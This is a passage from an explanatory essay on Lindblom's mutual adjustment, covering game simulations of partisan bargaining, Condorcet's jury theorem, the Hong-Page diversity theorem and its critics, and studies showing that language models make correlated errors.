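Planners have to weigh values too, and without an agreed formula their weights are also arbitrary to some degree. Lindblom therefore thought he only had to show that mutual adjustment sometimes produces better weights. Congress could try to agree on a formula first, but the formula would come out of partisan bargaining, so the arbitrariness would remain but be harder to see. However, if there is no agreed standard by which to condemn the weights that partisans arrive at, those weights can't be certified as satisfactory either.

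Lindblom's argument from consent is stronger. A democracy lasts only while its citizens keep accepting its basic procedures, and some groups demand concessions in return. Mutual adjustment shows when a group's frustration is becoming dangerous, and other groups can then decide whether to grant the concessions it demands. According to *Neo-Pluralism*, Robert Dahl, Lindblom's colleague at Yale, made a similar claim in 1967, that pluralism promotes the consent of all citizens, at least in the long run.

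Lindblom admitted that such demands can turn into blackmail, and suggested that this had perhaps happened in the fight against desegregation. The example weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. White segregationists made the demands, and the resulting harm fell on Black Americans, many of whom Southern states kept from voting at the time. A group gains influence in this process by being able to threaten the system, which has little to do with how badly a policy harms that group. His sixth hypothesis allows for this problem. He accepted that under some rules mutual adjustment leads to violence, as it does between nations.

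### Feasible or better

Lindblom argued from the process of mutual adjustment to the quality of its outcomes, as economists do when they trust a competitive market without inspecting each price. He did not claim to show directly that partisans reach better outcomes. He also required the process to meet certain conditions, and admitted that nobody could yet say what they were. Until someone can, his claim about outcomes is unproven, though his claim about feasibility does not depend on those conditions.

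Lindblom's comparison was also lopsided because, as Scharpf and Mohr point out, he measured mutual adjustment against an ideal planner who could not exist. An actual agency with ordinary competence might survey only part of a problem and still do better than partisans who ignore one another. Scharpf and Mohr add that his critique of planning won much more support than his defence of mutual adjustment. Bendor similarly judges that Lindblom's incrementalism has almost disappeared as a single strategy, while its main parts (searching close to existing policy, adapting repeatedly and using many minds) are flourishing in fields such as computer science. They are often used there together with the optimising methods that Lindblom associated with planners.

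### The retreat of 1979

In his 1979 essay "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", Lindblom suggested that small steps and mutual adjustment might be most useful for secondary issues. He thought grand issues, which concern the basic structure of a society, such as how it distributes wealth and power, would benefit from broad, speculative and sometimes utopian thinking about possible futures. One reason he narrowed his claim was the political power of business. In the 1960s he had suggested that a new group would generally form to balance any group that became too strong, but Social Science Works reports that he later rejected this idea outright.

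Narrow thinking and unequal power are different problems. If partisans merely think too narrowly about grand issues, someone can propose bolder ideas for them to fight over, since mutual adjustment allows partisans to be utopian. But if the same interests dominate every side, nobody powerful will support a bold idea, and there will be little conflict to expose its merits or faults. Lindblom pursued this second, more serious problem in his 1990 book, *Inquiry and Change*. Scharpf and Mohr think that he went too far in his self-criticism, and that mutual adjustment can produce larger reforms than his critics assumed.

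Lindblom's second thoughts about grand issues do not weaken his argument that central coordination is infeasible. Such issues are, if anything, harder for one mind to survey, and people disagree about them at least as much. His claim that mutual adjustment produces good results, however, now holds only under certain conditions. One can expect partisans to do well if the people who bear a harm notice it and organise while it can still be repaired, and if nobody who profits from the harm can veto the remedy.

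One also cannot simply reserve mutual adjustment for secondary issues, because a series of small decisions can settle a grand issue that nobody takes up directly. Whether the US government gets 30 days to assess an AI model before its release is a secondary issue. But by releasing one model after another, companies could settle the grand issue of whether anyone should build systems that people may be unable to control.

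## Computer simulations of the methods, alone and combined

Lindblom left others to work out when partisans reach good outcomes. Scharpf and Mohr took up the question in 1994 by programming a computer to play simple games under several of his methods. Such games can show how a method performs when nothing in the situation favours it, and how quickly it fails as the number of partisans grows, but not how well any actual government works.

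### How the games work

Each player has a few options, such as cutting the budget, raising taxes or borrowing more. For each combination of everybody's choices, called a cell, the program draws every player's payoff at random between 0 and 100. A change by one player therefore alters the payoffs of all the others. Scharpf and Mohr call this a "horror world". They reason that a method that works there will work more easily where people affect each other less.

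Play begins in a cell that represents the status quo, and players move one at a time. The player who can gain most by changing its own option goes first, assuming the others will stay put. Players can switch back later, and only the payoffs in the final cell count. Scharpf and Mohr add up those payoffs and place the total on a scale from 0 (the worst cell in the game) to 1 (the best). They treat payoffs as money, so one player's gain can offset another's loss.

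### One game under three methods

In one of their games, four players (A, B, C and D) have two options each, which makes 16 cells. These seven matter when play starts in cell 1:

| Cell | Options of A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 69 | 46 | 18 | 153 |
| **2** | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 97 | 29 | 52 | 0 | 178 |
| **4** | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 73 | 76 | 99 | 38 | 286 |
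| **5** | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 48 | 23 | 79 | 98 | 248 |
| **6** | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 42 | 60 | 60 | 31 | 193 |
| **9** | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 94 | 8 | 5 | 37 | 144 |
| **10** | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 24 | 71 | 31 | 34 | 160 |

Under parametric adjustment, A moves first, because it gains 77 points by switching to cell 2. That lowers B's payoff by 40 points and leaves D with zero. B then gains 47 by switching to cell 4, where no player can do better by moving alone. Cell 4 has the highest total of all 16 cells, but Scharpf and Mohr warn that the example isn't typical. The outcome also depends on D surviving a turn at zero. If D were a company and zero meant bankruptcy, B's move would come too late to help it.

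Scharpf and Mohr model deferential adjustment as a veto: any player can block a move that would leave it below its status quo payoff. B and D veto A's switch to cell 2. The initiative could pass to C or D, but B would veto C's move to cell 5, and B and C would both veto D's move to cell 9. Play is stuck at a total payoff of 153, even though all four players would be better off in cell 4. A and B would have to switch together to get there without hurting anyone on the way, but the players consider only one switch at a time.

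With bargaining, A can overcome the vetoes by compensating B and D for their losses. It gives B 40 points and D 18, and keeps 19 of the 77 it gained. The four players now have 39, 69, 52 and 18. D would gain 16 by moving to cell 10, but that wouldn't cover the 36 that A and C would lose between them. C would gain 8 by moving to cell 6, which is less than the 9 that B would lose. B then moves to cell 4, which gains it only 7 but makes everyone else better off too. Play ends where it did under parametric adjustment, but this time no player falls below its starting payoff on the way.

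### Each method alone

Scharpf and Mohr ran 100 games for each number of players, with two options per player. Parametric adjustment reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no player would abandon unilaterally, in 90 of the games with two players, 55 with four, 30 with six, 11 with eight and 6 with twelve. In a separate series with six players, the number of games that reached equilibrium fell from 24 to 4 as the options per player rose from two to five. An equilibrium usually had a higher total payoff than the status quo. Of 60 games with three players and three options, 28 reached equilibrium, and the total fell in five of those.

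The low counts are partly due to the rule about who moves next. In a random game with two options each, a player prefers its current option to the other with probability 1/2. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if this holds for all *n* players, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ combinations, a game has one equilibrium on average, however many players it has, and about 63 per cent of games with many players have at least one. Most of the games with twelve players must therefore have contained an equilibrium that the players never found.

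Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, proved that in large games players who take turns in a fixed rotation almost never reach an equilibrium, while players who move in a random order almost always do, provided that one exists. Scharpf and Mohr's rule isn't a fixed rotation, but it is also deterministic. Once play returns to an earlier cell with the same player about to move, it repeats the same loop forever, whereas a random order can break the loop. Real partisans don't take turns by a strict rule, so they may settle more often than Scharpf and Mohr's counts suggest. Settling could still take a long time, since twelve players with two options each have 4,096 possible cells, and the cell they settle in may be a bad one.

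Vetoes prevent players from changing their choices endlessly and prevent any loss compared with the status quo, but they also block most improvements. The table gives the average gain in the total payoff over thirty games with two options per player.

| Players | Deference, random start | Bargaining, random start | Deference, worst start | Bargaining, worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
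| **8** | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| **12** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A random start lies near the middle of the scale on average, so the players could gain about 0.5 at most. When four players bargained, they gained more than half of that, but when twelve bargained, they gained nothing. Gains were larger when the players started from the worst cell, because most of them were doing badly there and had less reason to object to a change.

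Bargaining fails with twelve players because the mover usually can't gain enough to compensate everyone it harms. A mover can gain at most 100 points. From a random start, five or six of the other eleven players typically lose, by an average of about 33 points each. The players who benefit contribute nothing, so the mover alone would owe around 180 points.

These results count against Lindblom's original account. He recognised that only a few people can negotiate with one another at once, so he expected most coordination to happen through parametric and deferential adjustment.

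### A small coalition that bargains with outsiders

Lindblom also wrote that partisans use several methods together. Scharpf and Mohr tested combinations built around a leading coalition, a small group whose members plan jointly and then deal with everyone else. The player with the most to gain starts the coalition and adds the partner with whom it can gain most, then a third, and so on. By pooling their options, three players with three options each can reach 26 other cells from the status quo, compared with only six if they act separately. Members choose the cell with the highest combined payoff for themselves and divide the gain using a formula meant to be fair.

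Much then depends on how the coalition must treat outsiders. Scharpf and Mohr compared four arrangements in games with eight players, each with three options.

When the coalition could impose its choice, a coalition of one often left the whole group worse off than before. Adding members raised the group's total on average, but lowered it in some individual games because the larger coalition gained at the outsiders' expense.

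If outsiders could respond with their own moves, they undid part of the coalition's gains. Most games never settled unless the coalition was large. The program scores a game that never settles as if nothing had changed, which Scharpf and Mohr admit is arbitrary. This scoring is harsh when play starts from the worst cell, because any other cell would have been an improvement.

If outsiders had vetoes, a coalition of two or three could raise the total from the worst cell to the middle of the scale. From a random start, a coalition needed five or six members out of eight to make a noticeable difference.

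Combining vetoes with compensation gave the best results. A coalition of two or three players then reached two thirds to three quarters of the best possible total, wherever play began. When play began at random, the players were already about halfway to that total, so the coalition closed only a third to a half of the remaining gap.

All eight players could reach the best cell if they planned together, but they would have to compare 6,561 cells and settle the division of gains between 28 pairs of players. A coalition of three has only 27 cells to compare and three pairs to settle. Scharpf and Mohr counted the steps each arrangement required and found that the number grows exponentially with the size of the coalition, but stays well below the number needed for planning by all eight as long as the coalition includes fewer than half of them. Steps and payoffs have no common unit, so the counts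 can't be used to determine which size is best.

The outcome also depends on which players form a coalition. In the four-player game, A and B could plan a joint move straight to cell 4, and neither C nor D would object. But the program would pair A with D, because those two could gain a combined 93 points in cell 9, and B and C would veto the move. Scharpf and Mohr note that coalitions facing vetoes would do better to recruit their likely opponents, although their published results use only coalitions of friends. They compare recruiting opponents to Bismarck's system of criss-crossing alliances, which his successors found too hard to manage. Germany fell back on a more harmonious alliance with Austria and Italy, which then confronted England, France and Russia.

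### What the result depends on

For a small coalition to do this well, the power to act must be spread among many players. Some of them must be willing to plan together, unless there are so few players that everyone can. A consent rule must also prevent players from making others worse off than they are now without their agreement. Scharpf and Mohr think that real institutions often come close to this. In the European Union of the early 1990s, for example, the Commission worked out proposals with a few interested member states but had to respect the vetoes of almost all the others.

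The consent rule protects whatever position people start from, whether or not they deserve it. If a factory already pollutes a river, people downstream have to pay it to stop. If the river is clean and they have a right to keep it clean, the factory has to pay them for permission to pollute. Both bargains could lead to the same amount of pollution, but the factory's owners are better off under the first and the people downstream are better off under the second.

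The players must also care about their own gains rather than their lead over the others. In the four-player game, B's last move, to cell 4, gains B 7 points, A 34, C 47 and D 20. A player that cared about its lead would refuse this move, and the game would stop more than 100 points short of the best total. Scharpf and Mohr saw this happen in Germany, where party competition disrupted the ordinary give and take between the federal government and the states when one major party controlled the Bundestag and the other controlled most of the states' votes in the Bundesrat.

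The simulation favors bargaining because it assumes that bargainers report their losses truthfully and at no cost. A could compensate B and D with up to 77 points for moving to cell 2. If B claimed to have lost 55 instead of 40, and D claimed 25 instead of 18, the compensation would total 80 and A would abandon a worthwhile move.

Another limitation is that random payoffs make a coalition's effects on outsiders as likely to be good as bad, whereas factories polluting a river all harm the people downstream. The total also excludes anyone who isn't a player, so an agreement can score well while hurting them.

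Scharpf and Mohr studied only situations in which the total could rise. They suspect that vetoes, even with compensation, would do more harm than good if everyone had to share an unavoidable loss, but they did not test this.

### An agency, a legislature and two interest groups

Random payoffs also leave out how opposition commonly tends to grow as a policy goes further. *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics* (Bendor and Moe, 1985) included this in a computer model of a consumer protection agency, a 101-member legislature, and two interest groups, consumers and business. Bendor and Moe saw the model as in many ways a formal version of Lindblom's "intelligence of democracy".

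Everyone in the simulation proceeds by trial and error, and nobody understands or directs the whole system. Each period, every legislator favours some change in the agency's budget, from a 10 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase, and the median position wins. The agency decides what share of the money to spend on enforcement. Enforcement helps consumers and costs businesses money, and both groups use votes and money to support or oppose legislators. A legislator who became more secure after the last step moves further in the same direction, and one who became less secure turns back. The agency adjusts its own efficiency in the same way.

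If *E* is the amount of enforcement, consumers receive benefits of 20*E* − 0.04*E*² and business bears costs of 0.023*E*². Consumers' political resources are 50 plus 5 per cent of their benefits. Business is better organised, so its resources are 10 plus 20 per cent of its costs. The two groups' resources are equal when *E* is about 184. Below that level consumers outspend business, so legislators gain by raising the agency's budget. Above it, they gain by cutting the budget. If the agency wants only a larger budget, enforcement settles at about 184 after swings that gradually shrink.

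The best level of enforcement for society is about 150, where the benefit of one more unit (20 − 0.08*E*) equals its cost to business (0.046*E*) plus the one unit of budget needed to pay for it. Legislators in the model never make this comparison, since they respond only to the total resources on each side. Bendor and Moe's formulas imply that society still gets about nine tenths of the best possible net benefit, although the agency wastes a quarter of its budget.

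That closeness depends heavily on the numbers they chose. If consumers' resources started from 10, as those of business do, the balance would fall at about 152, almost ideal. If business outspent consumers at every level, there would be no enforcement. A poorly organised group can also face a threshold, getting nothing until it has mobilised enough support to keep a programme going. Olson's argument about widely shared interests is a reason to expect such cases.

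The system can break down even when consumers are winning politically. Suppose the agency also values money that it can spend on things other than enforcement. It does less work, but consumers still outspend business, and legislators keep raising the budget to get more enforcement. The agency learns that being inefficient gets it more money, so its budget grows rapidly while enforcement falls towards zero. An agency that wants only a larger budget can also learn this by accident, if it happens to cut its efficiency first and the legislature was going to raise its budget anyway.

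Bendor and Moe found that very crude oversight prevents this explosion. In one version, legislators harass the agency with hearings and bad publicity whenever its budget has risen and its enforcement has fallen. Enforcement returns to 184, though the agency wastes half its money and needs a budget of 371, compared with 249 in the first case. Making consumers count the taxes they pay also stops the explosion, but the agency that likes to waste money then settles at 87 units of enforcement on a budget of 1,509.

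Oversight works here because the interest groups promptly tell the legislators when enforcement has fallen. The legislators need to know little else about the agency.

Bendor and Moe also simulated agencies that care only about policy. When consumers took taxes into account, an agency that wanted 100 units of enforcement got 101, by wasting 93 per cent of its budget. One that wanted 300 got only 174. Legislators can stop an agency from doing too much by cutting its budget, but they can't get it to do more than it wants by giving it more money.

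In Scharpf and Mohr's simulations, twelve players hardly ever settled under parametric adjustment, whereas more than a hundred decision-makers in Bendor and Moe's model usually do. This is probably because Bendor and Moe's decision-makers move in small steps along a single scale, and each step too far strengthens the side that wants to go back. The number of partisans may therefore matter less than whether the people a decision harms notice it and become better able to resist. Bendor and Moe assume that they do, and that losing one round doesn't severely weaken a group in the next. They acknowledge that if it did, the winners would accumulate advantages and the system would become unstable.

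### Several people working on the same problem

Partisans can also help by attempting the same task separately, so that one may succeed where another fails. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) used a mathematical model to prove that Lindblom was right about the benefits of having several decision-makers work on one problem, and of returning to it repeatedly, if areas of policy don't conflict or do so only in certain ways. Under other realistic kinds of conflict, both claims are wrong. Lindblom's better-known advice, to look for improvements close to existing policy, had even weaker support.

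Conflict could determine whether adding a second office helps. Suppose that two offices each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a way to reduce traffic jams. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. The second office is therefore useful if nothing else depends on the traffic. But if every solution sends more cars past people's homes, the second office also raises the chance of harming housing. The housing department may then close streets and bring the jams back.

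According to Clausen's *Jonathan Bendor* (2015), Bendor still recommends having many people work independently on a hard problem. His example is a hospital whose patients keep missing appointments. A team that includes a doctor, a statistician and a receptionist divides up the work and discovers, among other things, that a reminder 24 hours ahead works better than one 72 hours ahead. The team's members can recognise a good answer because they all want patients to turn up, whereas partisans may not agree on what counts as one.

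## What the jury and diversity theorems show about many judges

Two theorems show how much a group can gain when its members, like those of Bendor's hospital team, agree on what they are looking for. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published one in 1785 about groups that vote, and Lu Hong and Scott Page published the other in 2004 about groups whose members improve on one another's work. Partisans rarely meet the conditions of either theorem, so the two give only limited support to Lindblom's preference for many limited minds over one planner.

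### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that *n* is odd so there are no ties. Each person is right with probability *p*. Their errors are independent, so learning that one person is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

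where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Condorcet proved that if *p* is above one half, *P* rises as the group grows and gets as close to certainty as one likes.

If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

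The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally able. If an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 74 per cent of the time. The expert needs twelve such colleagues before the group's vote is more accurate than the expert's own judgement. This is one basis for the old argument for rule by experts, though the argument is useful only if people can tell who the experts are.

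### Errors that voters share

Independence is the assumption that fails most often. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, as *Jury Theorems* (2021) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Jurors hear the same witnesses, reason in similar ways and sit in the same hot room. If one of them is wrong, it is more likely that something misled them all.

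How much a majority improves on its members' judgment depends on how their errors are linked. Imagine 101 officials who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Half the time they all repeat the report of one consultant, who is also right 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise they judge independently, and their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98 of the time, or about 79 per cent. Adding more officials could not raise this above 80 per cent.

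The result is worse if each official separately tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the consultant. When the consultant is wrong, half the officials copy the mistake and 40 per cent of the rest make it on their own, so about 70 per cent vote the wrong way. The majority then nearly always agrees with the consultant and is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than one official alone. A very large group could outvote a mistaken consultant only if each official copied less than a sixth of the time.

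Officials can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Suppose the evidence is sound in two thirds of cases and misleading in the rest, and each official is right 80 per cent of the time when it is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Each official is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of a large group is right only when the evidence is sound.

| How the voters judge | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
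|---|---|---|---|
| **60% accurate, independent** | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| **60% accurate, all repeat one report half the time** | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| **60% accurate, evidence misleading in a third of cases** | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| **60% accurate, each separately copies one leader half the time** | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| **40% accurate, independent** | 40% | 25% | 2% |

One can try to rescue the theorem by applying it only to cases where the shared influences are the same. Within such a set of cases, the remaining errors may well be independent. But in some sets the witnesses are lying or the tests are faulty, so most people are wrong and adding more people makes the group less reliable. *Jury Theorems* calls this a tension between independence and competence, since the steps that make one assumption believable undermine the other. In the more modest version of the theorem that survives, a larger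 group is still more reliable than a smaller one if people face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence, but it can't be more reliable than the evidence.

If the 11 independent voters discussed the question and pooled their evidence perfectly before voting, they would all vote the same way, and each would be right 75 per cent of the time. The vote would then add no accuracy beyond what the discussion had achieved. An outsider who counted their agreement as 11 separate confirmations would be badly overconfident.

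### Diverse problem-solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied people who search for a solution and do not vote. Each solver takes the solution on the table and improves it until she gets stuck, and then the next one starts from there. The group stops when nobody can improve on what it has. Their theorem depends on these conditions:

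1. All the solvers value the possible solutions in the same way, and one solution is the best.
2. No solver ever makes a solution worse.
3. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
4. Whenever the current solution falls short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it.
5. One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Hong and Page compared two equal-sized groups of problem solvers. They drew one group at random from a pool, and formed the other by drawing a larger number of solvers and keeping the best performers. They proved that the random group does better for some choice of group size and number drawn.

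*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that fits the conditions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are designing a water filter. The table shows how much of a pollutant the filter removes after each person, working alone, has improved a given starting design.

| Starting design removes | After Ana | After Ben | After Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
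| **25%** | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| **50%** | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| **75%** | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| **100%** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | 75% | 69% | 69% |

Ana is the best designer, but she gets stuck at 50 per cent when she starts from either of the two worst designs. Ten copies of Ana would get stuck in the same place. Ana and Ben together always succeed, because she takes the worst design to 50 per cent, he takes it to 75, and she finishes the job.

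By Romaniega's own numbers, Ben and Cara can beat Ana as a group of two. They can bring any of the three poorer designs to 75 per cent, so they average 81 per cent. The example is therefore more favourable to Hong and Page than he intended, since he also claims that no group could beat Ana here unless she was in it.

Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. With step sizes of up to 12, the ten best solvers working together reached an average of 92.6, and ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck at the same points. But diversity only had to make up for a small difference in ability. In a run that Hong and Page describe in detail,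 the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

### The dispute over the theorem

The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this result central to an argument for democracy. In *Democratic Reason*, she defends democratic institutions for the quality of their decisions as well as for their fairness. She argues that including everyone is safest because nobody knows in advance which way of thinking a political problem will need. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, she also draws on Condorcet and argues that majority rule tends to produce smart decisions in the normal circumstances of politics. In her account, discussion among diverse citizens finds good options, and a majority vote then picks among them.

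*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 paper by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, shows that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may move the group from the first to the second while another moves it back, so that the group never reaches the best solution. The theorem holds only if no two solutions have the same value.

She also thinks the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six solvers, since the chance of missing any of them is less than one in a thousand. Ten thousand throws will select far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same solver, and by assumption fifty copies do no better than one. The group with all six wins because Hong and Page assumed that everyone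 together can always find the answer and that the best solver alone cannot. An employer has no copies to hire, and real people with identical skills could at least divide up the work.

Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. He is right that a simple theorem can be useful, since it can show which conditions produce a result. He goes too far if he also means to reject her objection about the missing condition, because anyone can check her counterexample by hand. The more serious problem for Landemore is condition 4, which assumes that somebody can always improve on the current solution. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a real electorate includes such a person, or that the others would recognise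 the improvement.

Romaniega shows how strong the conditions are. Under them, a large enough random group is almost certain to reach the perfect solution from any starting point and to agree on it unanimously. No legislature behaves like this, which suggests that legislatures don't meet the conditions.

### When experts win

The computer experiment doesn't depend on the theorem, so it could still be informative even if Thompson is right. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with groups of nine in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, and the random groups beat the groups of "best" solvers in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. But the "best" solvers were lucky in their steps rather than expert. The values around the circle were random, so a solver's score on one circle barely predicted its score on another (the correlation was 0.16).

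Grim and colleagues then smoothed the problem so that neighbouring points had similar values, much as small changes to a real policy usually have similar effects. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89, so the solvers that did best on one problem tended to do well on a new one. With somewhat more smoothing, groups of the best solvers narrowly beat random groups. Random groups won again when the solvers could use a wider range of step sizes. Expertise therefore helped most on smooth problems for which only a few methods were available.

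How the solvers worked together also mattered. In one version, all nine searched at once and then continued from the best point any of them had found. In this version, groups with at least one expert and at least one random solver beat groups made up entirely of either, and those with three or four experts did best. This result is a better guide for designing institutions than the slogan "diversity trumps ability", although it comes from a game about numbers on a circle. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, consider the original model too crude for comparing diversity with ability at all. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, object to its use in the debate between democracy and rule by experts.

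Thompson had also argued that the random groups benefited from randomness, not diversity. In her simulations, groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which counts the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because no number is in the same place. Grim and colleagues chose solvers whose steps overlapped as little as possible. Their measure is closer to the purpose of diversity, which is to give the group more things to try.

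### Dewey's experiments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared both theorems with a third model in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). The third model comes from John Dewey, an American philosopher of the early twentieth century, who thought of policies as experiments. A society tries a policy, the people who live with the results report what went wrong, and the society tries again.

Anderson prefers Dewey's model because it accounts for three features of democracy: citizens know different things, they discuss as well as vote, and they can send feedback through regular elections and protests. Condorcet's voters are interchangeable and vote once. Hong and Page's solvers differ, but they see the true value of every solution as soon as they try it, so they never need anyone to tell them that a policy has failed.

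Her example is community forestry in South Asia, where village groups managed forests but excluded women. Where women gather most of the firewood, a committee of men may not learn that its rules are unworkable until people are already breaking them. Including women would add not just votes but information about the results that nobody else can report.

Of the three models, Dewey's is the closest to Lindblom's. In Lindblom's highway example, as in Dewey's model, people respond to a plan once they feel its effects. Hong and Page's solvers also take turns improving a proposal, but they agree on what counts as an improvement, and Lindblom's highway planners and churchmen do not. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter criticises accounts of democracy that aim at correct decisions for tending to treat lasting dissent as a sign that somebody is wrong. For Lindblom, such dissent is to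 be expected among people with different values.

Dewey asks for more than Lindblom does, however. He hoped that people affected by a problem would come to see it as shared and investigate it together, whereas Lindblom's partisans may never discover that their problems are connected. Dewey's model also has no formula for calculating how often a society will get things right. Like Lindblom's early work, it relies on people being able to undo a failed experiment.

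### What partisans do instead

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes. Some questions about AI do, such as whether a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen. But whether a company should release that model depends on how much weight one gives to the danger, to the benefits and to who receives them. A developer may be asking whether a release will win customers while a state legislator asks whether it will harm residents, so it would be meaningless to count their conclusions as votes on the same question.

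The same difficulty arises in science. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of scientific problem-solving usually assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach, but that there may sometimes be no single way to assess the approaches. In the filter example, suppose Ben wants the cleanest water and Cara wants the cheapest filter. Ben replaces the 50 per cent design with the 75 per cent one, and Cara changes it back because it costs too much. They are stuck in the same loop as in Thompson's counterexample, and neither theorem covers the bargaining or deference that could end it.

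Partisans also don't settle matters by majority, so a company can release a model that most other developers think unsafe. If a single mistake is enough to cause the harm, it doesn't help that the majority was right. But Lindblom trusted that some group would act as watchdog for neglected values, and this is easier to achieve than a correct majority because it may be enough for one group to notice the problem. If ten groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a harm, their majority will almost always miss it, but the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Condorcet's warning about people who are usually wrong therefore doesn't apply to watchdogs.

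Watchdogs have a different weakness, which is that they raise false alarms. If each of the ten also has a 5 per cent chance of raising one when nothing is wrong, at least one will do so 40 per cent of the time. Somebody then has to decide which alarms to believe, and to persuade others to act on them. The 89 per cent figure also depends on independence, as Condorcet's theorem does. If the ten groups all rely on one source, they are no better than a single watchdog.

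Partisans may also hide what they know. The jury theorem assumes that jurors report their honest opinions, and Hong and Page's solvers pass on the best solution they have found. A developer knows the most about its own model and may profit from releasing it. If five evaluators work from test results that the developer selected, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion, however honest and capable they are.

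### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI can create a similar dependence among institutions that have no contact, if they consult similar language models (AI systems trained on text to produce text). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the models' mistakes are. They used two existing datasets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of these ratings with ratings they made themselves.

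Accurate models often agree because they are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the collection of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

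Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time with a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so people would also agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, good models will agree on the true answer and appear to share an error. Mistakes in the key would affect the most accurate models most, but they wouldn't explain near-identical errors between particular pairs of models or the similarity among models from the same company.

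*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models helps. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A majority vote among 15 independent judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, would be right 95 per cent of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, as the 60 per cent colleagues outvoted the expert.

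The same study found that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and concluded that the models collectively know the answer. That doesn't follow, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time. The best of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61 per cent, at three times the cost. Three judges of about that quality would have reached nearly 97 per cent if their errors had been independent. No debate among the judges did better than its strongest member working alone.

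The study gives a formula that helps explain such results. If *K* judges each err with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is proportional to

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

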